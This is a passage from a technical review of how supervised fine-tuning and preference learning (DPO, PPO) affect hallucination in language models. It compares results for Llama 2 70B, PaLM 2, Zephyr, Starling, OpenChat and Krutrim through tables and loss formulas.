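| Ordinary SFT, then DPO with factual pairs added | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| Revised SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
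| Revised SFT, then DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| Revised SFT, then DPO with factual pairs added | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 66.2% |

Ordinary SFT made biographies less accurate than those of the pretrained model, which scored 53.1 with five example biographies in its prompt. The SFT model wrote more true facts than the pretrained model, 21.1 against 15.3, but also twice as many false ones. Revised SFT recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Its biographies had 7.3 fewer false facts than those from ordinary SFT and only 1.2 fewer true ones, so most of the gain came from leaving out things the model would have got wrong. It followed instructions no worse than ordinary SFT, with a win rate of 51.2% in a direct comparison.

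DPO then lowered the biography score of both models, by 3.2 points after revised SFT and 2.4 points after ordinary SFT. Revised SFT therefore did not prevent the decline, but the model trained with it started 4.8 points higher and was still 4.0 points ahead after DPO. DPO multiplied the ratio of false to true facts by about 1.14 in the revised model and 1.10 in the ordinary one. These factors roughly match what the reweighting formula from the first section predicts when the reward has the same bias in both runs and the optimization is mild.

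The decline came from the facts that DPO added. It added 3.5 true facts and 8.2 false ones to the average biography after ordinary SFT, and 4.1 and 9.2 after revised SFT. In both cases only about 30% of the added facts were true, well below the accuracy of what the models wrote before DPO.

Length alone does not explain this. With the ordinary start, DPO made biographies about 22% longer but lengthened answers on Alpaca Fact by 64%, where the score rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, answers grew by 69%, with seven more true facts and only one more false fact per answer. The FAVA score still fell slightly because FActScore gives short and long answers equal weight in its average. Longer answers seem to reduce accuracy mainly when the model has little more correct information to add, as with an obscure actor.

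Adding factual preference pairs to DPO helps whether training starts from ordinary or revised SFT. With ordinary SFT, the pairs raised the biography score by 2.6 points over ordinary DPO, while revised SFT raised it by 4.0. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the factual pairs helped more, adding about 3.5 points on each, compared with just over two for revised SFT. Combining revised SFT with factual pairs gave the best result after DPO on all three sets. Using factual pairs alone after ordinary SFT raised the biography score to 47.1 but left the win rate at only 40.8%.

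Sorting the prompts also mattered. Mixing human and self-written answers for every prompt, without sorting them, gave a slightly lower biography score than revised SFT (48.4) and a 47.6% win rate against ordinary SFT.

Each SFT model wrote and graded its own preference pairs, so DPO used the same procedure on different data for each, and the revised model's lead may partly reflect better pairs. The fact checker used for the factual pairs also works much like FActScore, so the gains from those pairs could partly come from tuning to that metric. This second concern doesn't apply to revised SFT, which used no fact checker.

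Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of the same pretrained model, had the lowest biography score at 33.2. It stated about as many true facts as the other models after DPO, along with 43.6 false ones. The automatic judge still preferred its answers to those of the ordinary DPO model about two times in three, which shows how little a general preference test reveals about invented facts. Llama-2-Chat's training data is proprietary, and Lin and colleagues had no SFT-only version, so it's unclear which training stage lowered its score.

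### Does imitating unknown facts teach guessing?

The usual explanation for such results is that SFT on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. If the model lacks information about where a village is and SFT trains it to name a county anyway, it may learn to name a county whenever someone asks about a village.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and the pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other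 questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, since the model had fitted few of them. With 50 passes it fitted them all, and accuracy on the test questions fell. A linear equation described the pattern well ($R^2=0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

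Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, and accuracy is in percent. If half the examples in a dataset are unknown, fitting all of the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training, also a drop of 4.2 points.

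Part of the loss was on facts the model had known well. After 50 passes over unknown examples alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the pretrained model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" removed most of the problem. After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, the same accuracy as at the best stopping point.

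Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more precise account of the habit. They propose that a model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training examples settles for the single best blind guess across all of them,

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

where $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the example answer or reward for each, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the distribution $P$ may not depend on the question. Faced with an unfamiliar question later, the model falls back on this guess.

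They tested the idea on pretrained Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's answers moved closer to an even split between B and C as the material became less familiar. In a second experiment, they relabeled unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that answer mostly to unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave that answer equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

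Whether a model guesses blindly also depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, since a wrong guess scored no lower, but it tended to abstain when abstaining scored 0. In that case, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%.

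This account fits the 70B results better than the slow memorization in the PaLM experiments does. Lin and colleagues trained for 500 steps in batches of 32, a little over three passes through the ordinary SFT data. In the PaLM experiments, unknown examples did little harm that early in training, though the models, tasks and learning rates differ. A model can learn that biographies are long and full of dates without memorizing the unfamiliar ones. After factuality-aware training, by contrast, Lin and colleagues' model gave shorter and vaguer answers about a little-known actress.

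The loss of known facts may have a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the short-question experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and also found a loss of about 15 points on facts the model had known. They then taught one model invented facts about places. With 10,000 invented places whose names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points. With random codes in place of names, it fell by 2.1 points. If the model had just learned to guess, the two drops should have been similar. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite similar old ones.

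The remedy they tested resembles the KL penalty in preference learning. During SFT, they penalized the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a copy saved after one pass over known facts. This cut forgetting from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Their experiments did not test what a model does when asked about something it never knew, such as an obscure person's biography. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

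Restricting SFT to facts the model already knows has also worked outside short questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary instruction data and found that the model hallucinated less and largely kept its general abilities. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta adopted a similar principle for Llama 3.

### When an extra SFT round does not help

More SFT before preference learning does not necessarily reduce hallucination, which also depends on the reward model. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B by SFT to write biographies, and 47% of the facts it stated were true. They then ran PPO on that model twice, with different reward models. The first reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's biographies and scored answers about unfamiliar people too highly. PPO with it raised the share of true facts to 53%. The second was trained on biographies written by Llama 2 7B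 itself, where answers about unfamiliar people mostly had low scores, and PPO with it raised the share to 64%. Because both runs started from the same SFT model, the 11-point difference came from the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues tested adding a round of SFT before DPO. Baichuan1-Chat answered short questions, and a verifier checked its answers against a key. They then ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, either immediately or after SFT on the tuning data.

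| Training of Baichuan1-Chat | Correct on short questions | Change in average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.24% | – |
| SFT only (one correct answer per question) | 51.33% | +1.29 |
| SFT, then DPO | 54.74% | +4.03 |
| DPO only, smaller dataset | 57.37% | +3.90 |
| DPO only, full dataset | 58.29% | +4.97 |

DPO alone did better on the short questions with either dataset, and on the overall average with the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that Baichuan1-Chat had written both the correct and the incorrect answers, so there was little mismatch for SFT to correct. But the model had already received chat tuning. The experiment shows that another round of SFT can be useless or slightly harmful for such a model, but it doesn't test whether a pretrained model can go without SFT.

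The same limit applies to their test of the method from *FLAME*, which they ran on Baichuan1-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. It raised the average by less than one point on either model, and Qwen's accuracy on short questions fell from 56.3% to 55.2%. Both models had already been trained on their developers' SFT data before they were trained on the revised examples, and a more careful SFT stage may help less after an ordinary one.

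Factual preference training can also transfer poorly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat-tuned Llama models on biography pairs with five preference methods. Most methods improved results on biographies, but results on other kinds of question either rose only slightly or fell. The 70B models may have avoided this problem because their factual pairs covered many subjects.

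### Repairing the preference labels

If the preference data favors a false answer, a developer can correct the data instead of strengthening SFT. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with F-DPO, a variant of DPO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first labels every answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. For example, if the preferred answer confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the rejected one is just "Canberra", the swap makes "Canberra" the preferred answer.

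The second change is to the loss. In the notation used earlier for DPO,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 for every other pair. Subtracting $\lambda$ keeps up the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which ordinary DPO would let fade. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, a pair that the model already separates by 20 units has about 12% of the maximum weight in ordinary DPO. With $\lambda=100$, the value in the main experiments, it keeps nearly all of it.

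All seven starting models were instruction-tuned. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Starting model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
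| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made hallucination more common in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven and improved on the starting model for every model except Gemma-2-2B. Since the models and their earlier SFT were the same in both columns, the difference must come from the preference stage. The size of the gains is less certain because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results. In a sample check, its factuality scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores.

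Chaduvula and colleagues also tried SFT on factually correct answers before preference learning. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-14B chose the single true option 50.0% of the time before any of this training. Factual SFT lowered that to 39.3%, and F-DPO afterwards raised it to 56.1%, but F-DPO without the SFT reached 58.5%. Ordinary DPO also scored slightly lower with factual SFT first, at 45.2% compared with 47.2%. However, the SFT data was checked for whether it was true, not for whether Qwen already knew it, while the revised SFT for Llama 2 70B tried to use only what the model already knew.

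## Zephyr-7B and Starling-7B: how much the supervised start matters

The Llama 2 70B experiments compared two versions of SFT, and both gave DPO a model that could already hold a conversation. Zephyr-7B and Starling-7B, two small open models from late 2023, cover a wider range of starting points. Zephyr's developers tested what happens without SFT, and Starling began from an unusually strong supervised model. Newer models have long overtaken both, but other researchers still use Zephyr's recipe as a test bed. Both models descend from Mistral AI's pretrained Mistral 7B, so the differences between them come from post-training.

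### Zephyr's data

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe developed at the AI company Hugging Face that uses no human labels. The SFT data came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A first model trained on the whole set made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

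The model learned both habits from the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. The developers fixed them by correcting the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtering out the unhelpful answers. They kept about 200,000 conversations, roughly a seventh of the original set.

Zephyr-7B's preference training used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria that included honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. DPO then ran on these pairs with $\beta=0.1$.

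### DPO without SFT

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage, to find out what each stage contributed. They scored the resulting models on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions, and its score is the share on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

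| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO alone did far worse than SFT alone. After SFT, one epoch of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and almost nothing on AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 1.2 points. The released Zephyr, with three epochs of DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

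The DPO-only model, which skipped SFT, struggled with the chat template. On an MT-Bench question about your position in a race after you overtake the second runner, it correctly answered that you are now second, but then failed to stop and repeatedly printed the markers for the system, user and assistant turns. Some of its low score is therefore probably due to the extra text after its answers rather than the answers themselves.

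The two loss functions may explain this difference. A pretrained model has not learned to end its answers with a particular marker. SFT includes that marker among the tokens the model must predict, so every conversation directly trains the model to stop. DPO compares two finished answers that normally end in the same way, so it provides almost no training signal for stopping, and the model largely continues the text as it did after pretraining. Zephyr's DPO stage also used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the SFT rate, which made the model unlikely to learn a new format incidentally.

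Some SFT is therefore necessary for this recipe, though the test shows little about how much. More is not necessarily better. In the third row of the table, the AlpacaEval score fell by seven points, nearly four standard errors, after extra SFT on the best answers in the preference data. Tunstall and colleagues describe this step as making no impact, which understates the drop. The later Olmo 3 experiment with SFT on preferred answers had a similar result.

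The test also doesn't show that SFT removes hallucination, because neither benchmark counts false statements. Tunstall and colleagues caution that GPT-4 as a judge is biased toward models distilled from it and toward verbose answers that may be wrong. The follow-up to the race question shows that a well-formed answer can still be wrong. It changes "second person" to "last person", which makes the situation impossible because nobody is behind the last runner. The model with both stages stopped where it should, but it still explained the runner's new position, using an example of ten people.

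Another sample concerns a startup that spends $8,000 on software in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and the DPO model corrected this to $12,000. Asked about a third year at half the previous amount, the DPO model correctly answered $2,000, but added that the three-year total was $12,000 when it is $14,000. Tunstall and colleagues had chosen this example to show the DPO model's strength. One sample proves little, but DPO also added this kind of error, an unrequested false detail, to the Llama 2 biographies.

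Even the format problem was only partly solved. OpenChat's *Advancing Open-source Language Models with Mixed-Quality Data*, the web page for a rival model, reports that Zephyr scored 5.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The page says that Zephyr often failed to follow prompts containing worked examples, probably because its training data consisted only of chat. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Zephyr scored 39.8% in OpenChat's chat-style test and 61.4% in the public leaderboard results that Tunstall and colleagues reported. The same model took both tests, so much of the gap probably comes from their format rather than from what Zephyr knew. SFT had taught Zephyr the chat format, but neither training stage had prepared it for a different one.

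### Starling's supervised start

Starling's developers, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, didn't train their own SFT model. They began with OpenChat 3.5, whose supervised training differed from ordinary SFT. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, start from the observation that public conversation data mixes good and mediocre answers, while ordinary SFT gives every example equal weight. In their main experiments, about 6,000 of 70,000 conversations came from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. Their method weights each example by its source:

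$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r_c}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the source of the conversation and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the dataset with its source labels. The reward $r_c$ is 1 for GPT-4 and a smaller number $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5, so a GPT-4 conversation counts $\exp((1-\alpha)/\beta)$ times as much as a GPT-3.5 one. Each source also has its own chat template. At inference, the model always receives the GPT-4 template, which steers it toward the better answers.

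Wang and colleagues call this conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning because they derive it from the KL-penalized objective. In practice it is supervised training with weights and labels. The model samples no answers during training, and nobody compares two answers to the same prompt. A Llama 2 13B model trained this way scored 89.5% on AlpacaEval. Vicuna, which used ordinary SFT on conversations from the same public source, scored 78.8%, and Llama-2-Chat 13B, which also went through RLHF, scored 81.1%.

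OpenChat 3.5 is Mistral 7B trained with the method on a broader mix of data. In *Update dataset details in model card*, the developer imone lists shared ChatGPT conversations, the instruction collection OpenOrca, and sets for arithmetic and programming among the notable parts of that mix. OpenChat 3.5 scored 7.81 on MT-Bench before any preference training, above Zephyr's 7.34 after DPO.

The difference between the two supervised starts, 7.81 against 6.64, is larger than either model's gain from preference tuning. This doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, since the data also differed. The judge was GPT-4, whose answers were also part of OpenChat's training data.

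### What AI preferences changed

In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained OpenChat 3.5 further with a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm called advantage-induced policy alignment. GPT-4, rather than people, provided the preferences. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, or 3.8 million answer pairs. GPT-4 tends to favor the answers it reads first, so the developers devised a way to counter that bias.

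| Measure | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | 88.51% | 91.99% |
| MMLU | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Starling's chat scores rose, but its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed flat. The Decoder reports that the developers also found that mathematics and coding scores stayed the same or fell slightly. GPT-4 had ranked the training answers and also graded both chat benchmarks, so the gains show that Starling learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, which human users may not prefer.

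Changing the supervised data had a very different effect. When OpenChat's developers updated their model in December 2023, using a new data mix with more mathematics, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 55.5% to 68.9%. Its MT-Bench score slipped from 7.81 to 7.76, so the update would have looked slightly worse judged by chat scores alone.

Starling's developers warned that its output "can be verbose in rare cases" and suggested setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They repeated the warning for a later version, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, which Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained with PPO and a larger reward model. It scored 8.12 on MT-Bench. Both versions perform worse without the exact chat template, which is unsurprising because supervised training used the template as a signal of quality.

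The Decoder lists hallucination among Starling's weaknesses, along with poor reasoning and vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass safety training. OpenChat's page also warns of invented information in the December version of the starting model. Hallucination was therefore probably present before the training on AI preferences, and it certainly remained afterwards. Neither team published a rate, so it is unknown whether preference training made hallucination more or less common. InstructGPT and Llama 2 70B give some reason to suspect that wordier models hallucinate more, but Starling's figures can't confirm it.

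### Can SFT be too strong?

Zephyr's developers found that the length of SFT affected how well DPO worked afterwards. Their best model was trained with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When they trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO made the result worse.

A later experiment tested the intensity of SFT more directly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, a different group from OpenChat's developers, point out that ordinary SFT contains nothing to hold the model near its pretrained starting point. They derive the SFT loss from an objective that does include a KL penalty, but the penalty's effect disappears. The pretrained model $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is fixed, so

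$$\nabla_\theta\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The SFT model can therefore drift a long way, and DPO then uses it as the reference. The simplest remedy is to take smaller steps.

Wang and colleagues cut the SFT learning rate from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 8B and $1\times10^{-6}$ for Mistral 7B. They used Zephyr's two datasets and kept the DPO settings the same, with $\beta=0.01$. AlpacaEval 2 is a harder version of AlpacaEval that compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar comparison on harder prompts.

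| Base model and SFT learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO | MT-Bench after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5.8% | 17.3% | 19.7% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 6.3% | 19.4% | 21.1% | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5.7% | 15.6% | 11.7% | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B, $1\times10^{-6}$ | 6.7% | 21.5% | 21.6% | 6.5 |

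The lower rate hardly changed the SFT models' own AlpacaEval 2 scores, but after DPO it raised them by about two points for Llama and six for Mistral. The baselines were models released by another group, and the table has one model per setting, so the smaller differences could be noise. The MT-Bench scores use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and are not comparable with Zephyr's.

Results were also less consistent with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. With SimPO, the lower rate raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

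A second test supports the explanation better than the learning rate alone. Wang and colleagues derived SFT objectives in which the pull toward the pretrained model survives. One of them maximizes

$$u-\tfrac{1}{4}u^2,\qquad u=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}+\Delta V$$

where $\Delta V$ is a correction that the researchers estimate from the model's own outputs. The gradient of $u$ is multiplied by $1-u/2$, so the push to imitate an example weakens as $u$ grows and stops at $u=2$. On AlpacaEval 2, this gave slightly worse SFT models than the ordinary loss at the lower learning rate (6.2% against 6.7% for Mistral) and better ones after DPO (23.1% against 21.5%). The best SFT model is thus not necessarily the best starting point, and a developer who tunes SFT by its own scores may choose the wrong one.

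Much of the benefit of SFT also seems to come early. When the researchers stopped SFT at different points and ran DPO from each, performance rose quickly with more SFT and then leveled off. They judged the basic adjustment complete after 150 steps. At 128 conversations per step, that is about 19,000 conversations, a tenth of the dataset.

These results cover chat quality, not hallucination. They also conflict with InstructGPT's 16 epochs of SFT and with the security experiments in *From SFT to RL*, where extensive SFT helped. A model may need long supervised training to learn a difficult skill but only a little to learn the style of a chat assistant. That could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested it across both kinds of task.

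### Light SFT against the official Instruct model

Much more training before preference tuning can also give better results, if the extra training covers more than chat. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) applied DPO to two versions of Llama 3 8B. The first was the pretrained model after one epoch of training on human-written conversations from OpenAssistant2. The second was Meta's official Instruct model, which had been through far more SFT, as well as preference learning. The results below cover AlpacaEval 2 and five of the eight other benchmarks. IFEval is the closest to a count of format errors, because its requests have constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

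| Benchmark | Light SFT | Light SFT, then DPO | Instruct | Instruct, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.0 | 18.5 | 33.4 | 40.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 37.1 | 32.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 33.6 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.0 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.7 |

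DPO improved the lightly tuned model's instruction following by 7.5 points, but the model still finished 13 points behind Instruct. The gap widened in mathematics, where DPO lowered the lightly tuned model's score by 4.6 points and Instruct gained slightly. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, a remedy tested in the Ling and Llama 3 experiments, instead raised the lightly tuned model's mathematics score to 42.1.

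The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because the stronger start came partly from Meta's preference learning and the two models learned from different pairs. The lightly tuned model learned from about 7,000 existing comparisons between other models' answers, while Instruct learned from its own answers, ranked by a reward model. Rashidinejad and Tian ran a second comparison with UltraFeedback prompts, but its benchmark results for Instruct after DPO are identical to those for another method in the first comparison. This is probably a copying error, so the first comparison is safer to rely on.

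Even so, the advantage varies greatly between benchmarks. Before DPO, the model with the heavier start scored 38 points higher in mathematics and 21 points higher in following checkable instructions. On TruthfulQA it scored 2.2 points higher before DPO and 1.7 after. TruthfulQA is multiple choice here, so it doesn't measure how often either model invents facts in its own answers.

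## Krutrim: extra supervised rounds before preference learning

Unlike the developers of Zephyr and Starling, the Indian company Krutrim published a count of its model's false statements after SFT. It also added a second round of SFT aimed at the faults it had found. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 7 billion parameters, is meant for Indian languages, and is now called Krutrim-1. The company first released it in January 2024. Krutrim pretrained the model itself on two trillion tokens, because Indian languages make up only about 1% of Common Crawl, a standard collection of web pages. It could therefore have compared the model at every stage of training, but it published only part of the information needed for that comparison.

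### The first round and the faults it left

The first SFT round covered translation in both directions between English and Indian languages, summarization, step-by-step reasoning, conversation, sensitive topics, general knowledge, programming, and questions about the model's own identity. Kallappa and colleagues do not say how many examples each category had. They warn that long SFT on large datasets can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining.

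After this round, the model gave false facts in answer to about 33% of factual questions. The developers also tested it on adversarial questions and questions containing a mistake, and it went along with the mistake about 14% of the time, which they call confirmation bias. To give an invented example, a model with this fault would name a year if asked "In which year did India first win the football World Cup?", although India has never won it.

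Both rates are hard to interpret. The developers don't give the number of questions, the languages or the method of judging, and they don't report either rate again after the next round of training.

### The factual round

The second SFT round started from the first round's model. It aimed to teach the model to answer factual questions only from sources supplied in the prompt, to point out an ambiguity or false assumption in a question instead of answering it, and to decline when the sources did not contain the answer.

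Krutrim has not described how it made the data, so the size of the set, its languages and who wrote the answers are unknown. The aims imply that some examples pair a question with passages that lack the answer, to teach the model to decline, and that some contain a false premise and a reply that rejects it, to teach the model to correct the user.

This remedy differs from the one for Llama 2 70B, which limited the supervised answers to what the model had already learned. Krutrim's system runs a web search and puts the pages it finds in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have learned the answer. This turns open questions into closed-domain ones, on which SFT had worked well for InstructGPT. The training examples also don't encourage guessing, since every fact in a good answer can be copied from the passages.

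This remedy depends on the quality of the search results, because a model that follows its sources perfectly will repeat their errors. The training also provides little evidence about how the model behaves without a search engine.

### Before and after

The developers' only before-and-after figures compare two versions of the product. Their staff graded answers to real users' questions, which fell into three groups: factual questions, ambiguous or factually incorrect ones, and "generation-based" ones. They graded each answer good, bad or "refrained", which meant that the model declined or gave nothing relevant. Kallappa and colleagues report the shares of good and bad answers, and the last column below gives the remainder as the refrained share.

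| System | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim, launch version | 68.67% | 18.93% | 12.4% |
| Krutrim, later version | 79.13% | 7.47% | 13.4% |
| Conversational search engine 1 | 80.87% | 19.17% | none |
| Conversational search engine 2 | 77.43% | 6.13% | 16.4% |

Wrong answers fell by 11.5 percentage points and correct answers rose by 10.5, so the later version improved mainly by answering correctly more often, not by declining more often. This is good for users but makes the cause harder to identify. Training a model to decline should turn wrong answers into refusals, but turning them into correct answers requires better sources or better use of them. An improved search engine could have supplied better sources without any change to the model.

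The figures also don't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO. Krutrim's release page for the 7B model describes pretraining, SFT and then evaluation, with no preference training in between, so the launch version may not have had any. If so, the later version may differ from it in the factual round, DPO and the search system all at once. The 33% from the earlier test also can't serve as a baseline for the 7.47%, because nothing indicates that the questions were the same.

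For DPO, the developers used $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the same values as Zephyr's, and about 20,000 examples on safety topics. If the preferred answers in those pairs were, on average, as accurate as the rejected ones, the reweighting formula implies that DPO would largely preserve the effects of the factual round. But the developers added data on other, unlisted alignment topics in later phases, and some of that data could have favored longer or more confident answers.

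Krutrim's developers observed that the preference data for DPO needed a balanced mix of languages, or the model began to lose its abilities in the underrepresented ones. Multilingual SFT alone was evidently not enough to protect those abilities.

### Code, mathematics, format and translation

Krutrim's first SFT round included programming and translation, but Kallappa and colleagues describe no round for answer format and report no rate of format errors. They mention mathematics mainly as something to add through continual pretraining (further pretraining on new text before SFT). The first model was weak in these areas, according to scores Krutrim published with its next model, Krutrim-2. Mistral-NeMo-Instruct is another company's chat model with the same architecture as Krutrim-2. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

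| Benchmark | Krutrim-1 (7B) | Mistral-NeMo-Instruct (12B) | Krutrim-2 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming, ten attempts) | 0% | 23% | 80% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7% | 74% | 71% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 27% | 46% | 73% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 44% | 72% | 62% |
| IN22, English to Indian languages | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

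Krutrim-1's score of zero on HumanEval is suspicious, since Kallappa and colleagues show a sample in which it writes a program and explains it in an Indian language. With ten attempts at each problem, even a model that codes poorly should occasionally solve an easy one. Perhaps the test program couldn't read the answers, which would make this a format error, but we can't tell from the published scores whether that happened or the code was bad. The weakness in mathematics looks more genuine, because Krutrim-1 also scored only 6% on a test of simple arithmetic, against 16% for the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat.

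Kallappa and colleagues report that Krutrim-1 beat GPT-3.5 at translation in all seven languages they tested. The comparison is unreliable because they list the same seven scores for GPT-3.5 on translation as on a paraphrase test, probably through a copying error. They report no translation scores from before SFT.

Some language problems began in pretraining. The developers found that the model could fail to learn a language if its texts were all short, as they saw with Hindi, or all long, as with Gujarati. Waiting until SFT to fix this would be inefficient.

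### What a fair test would need

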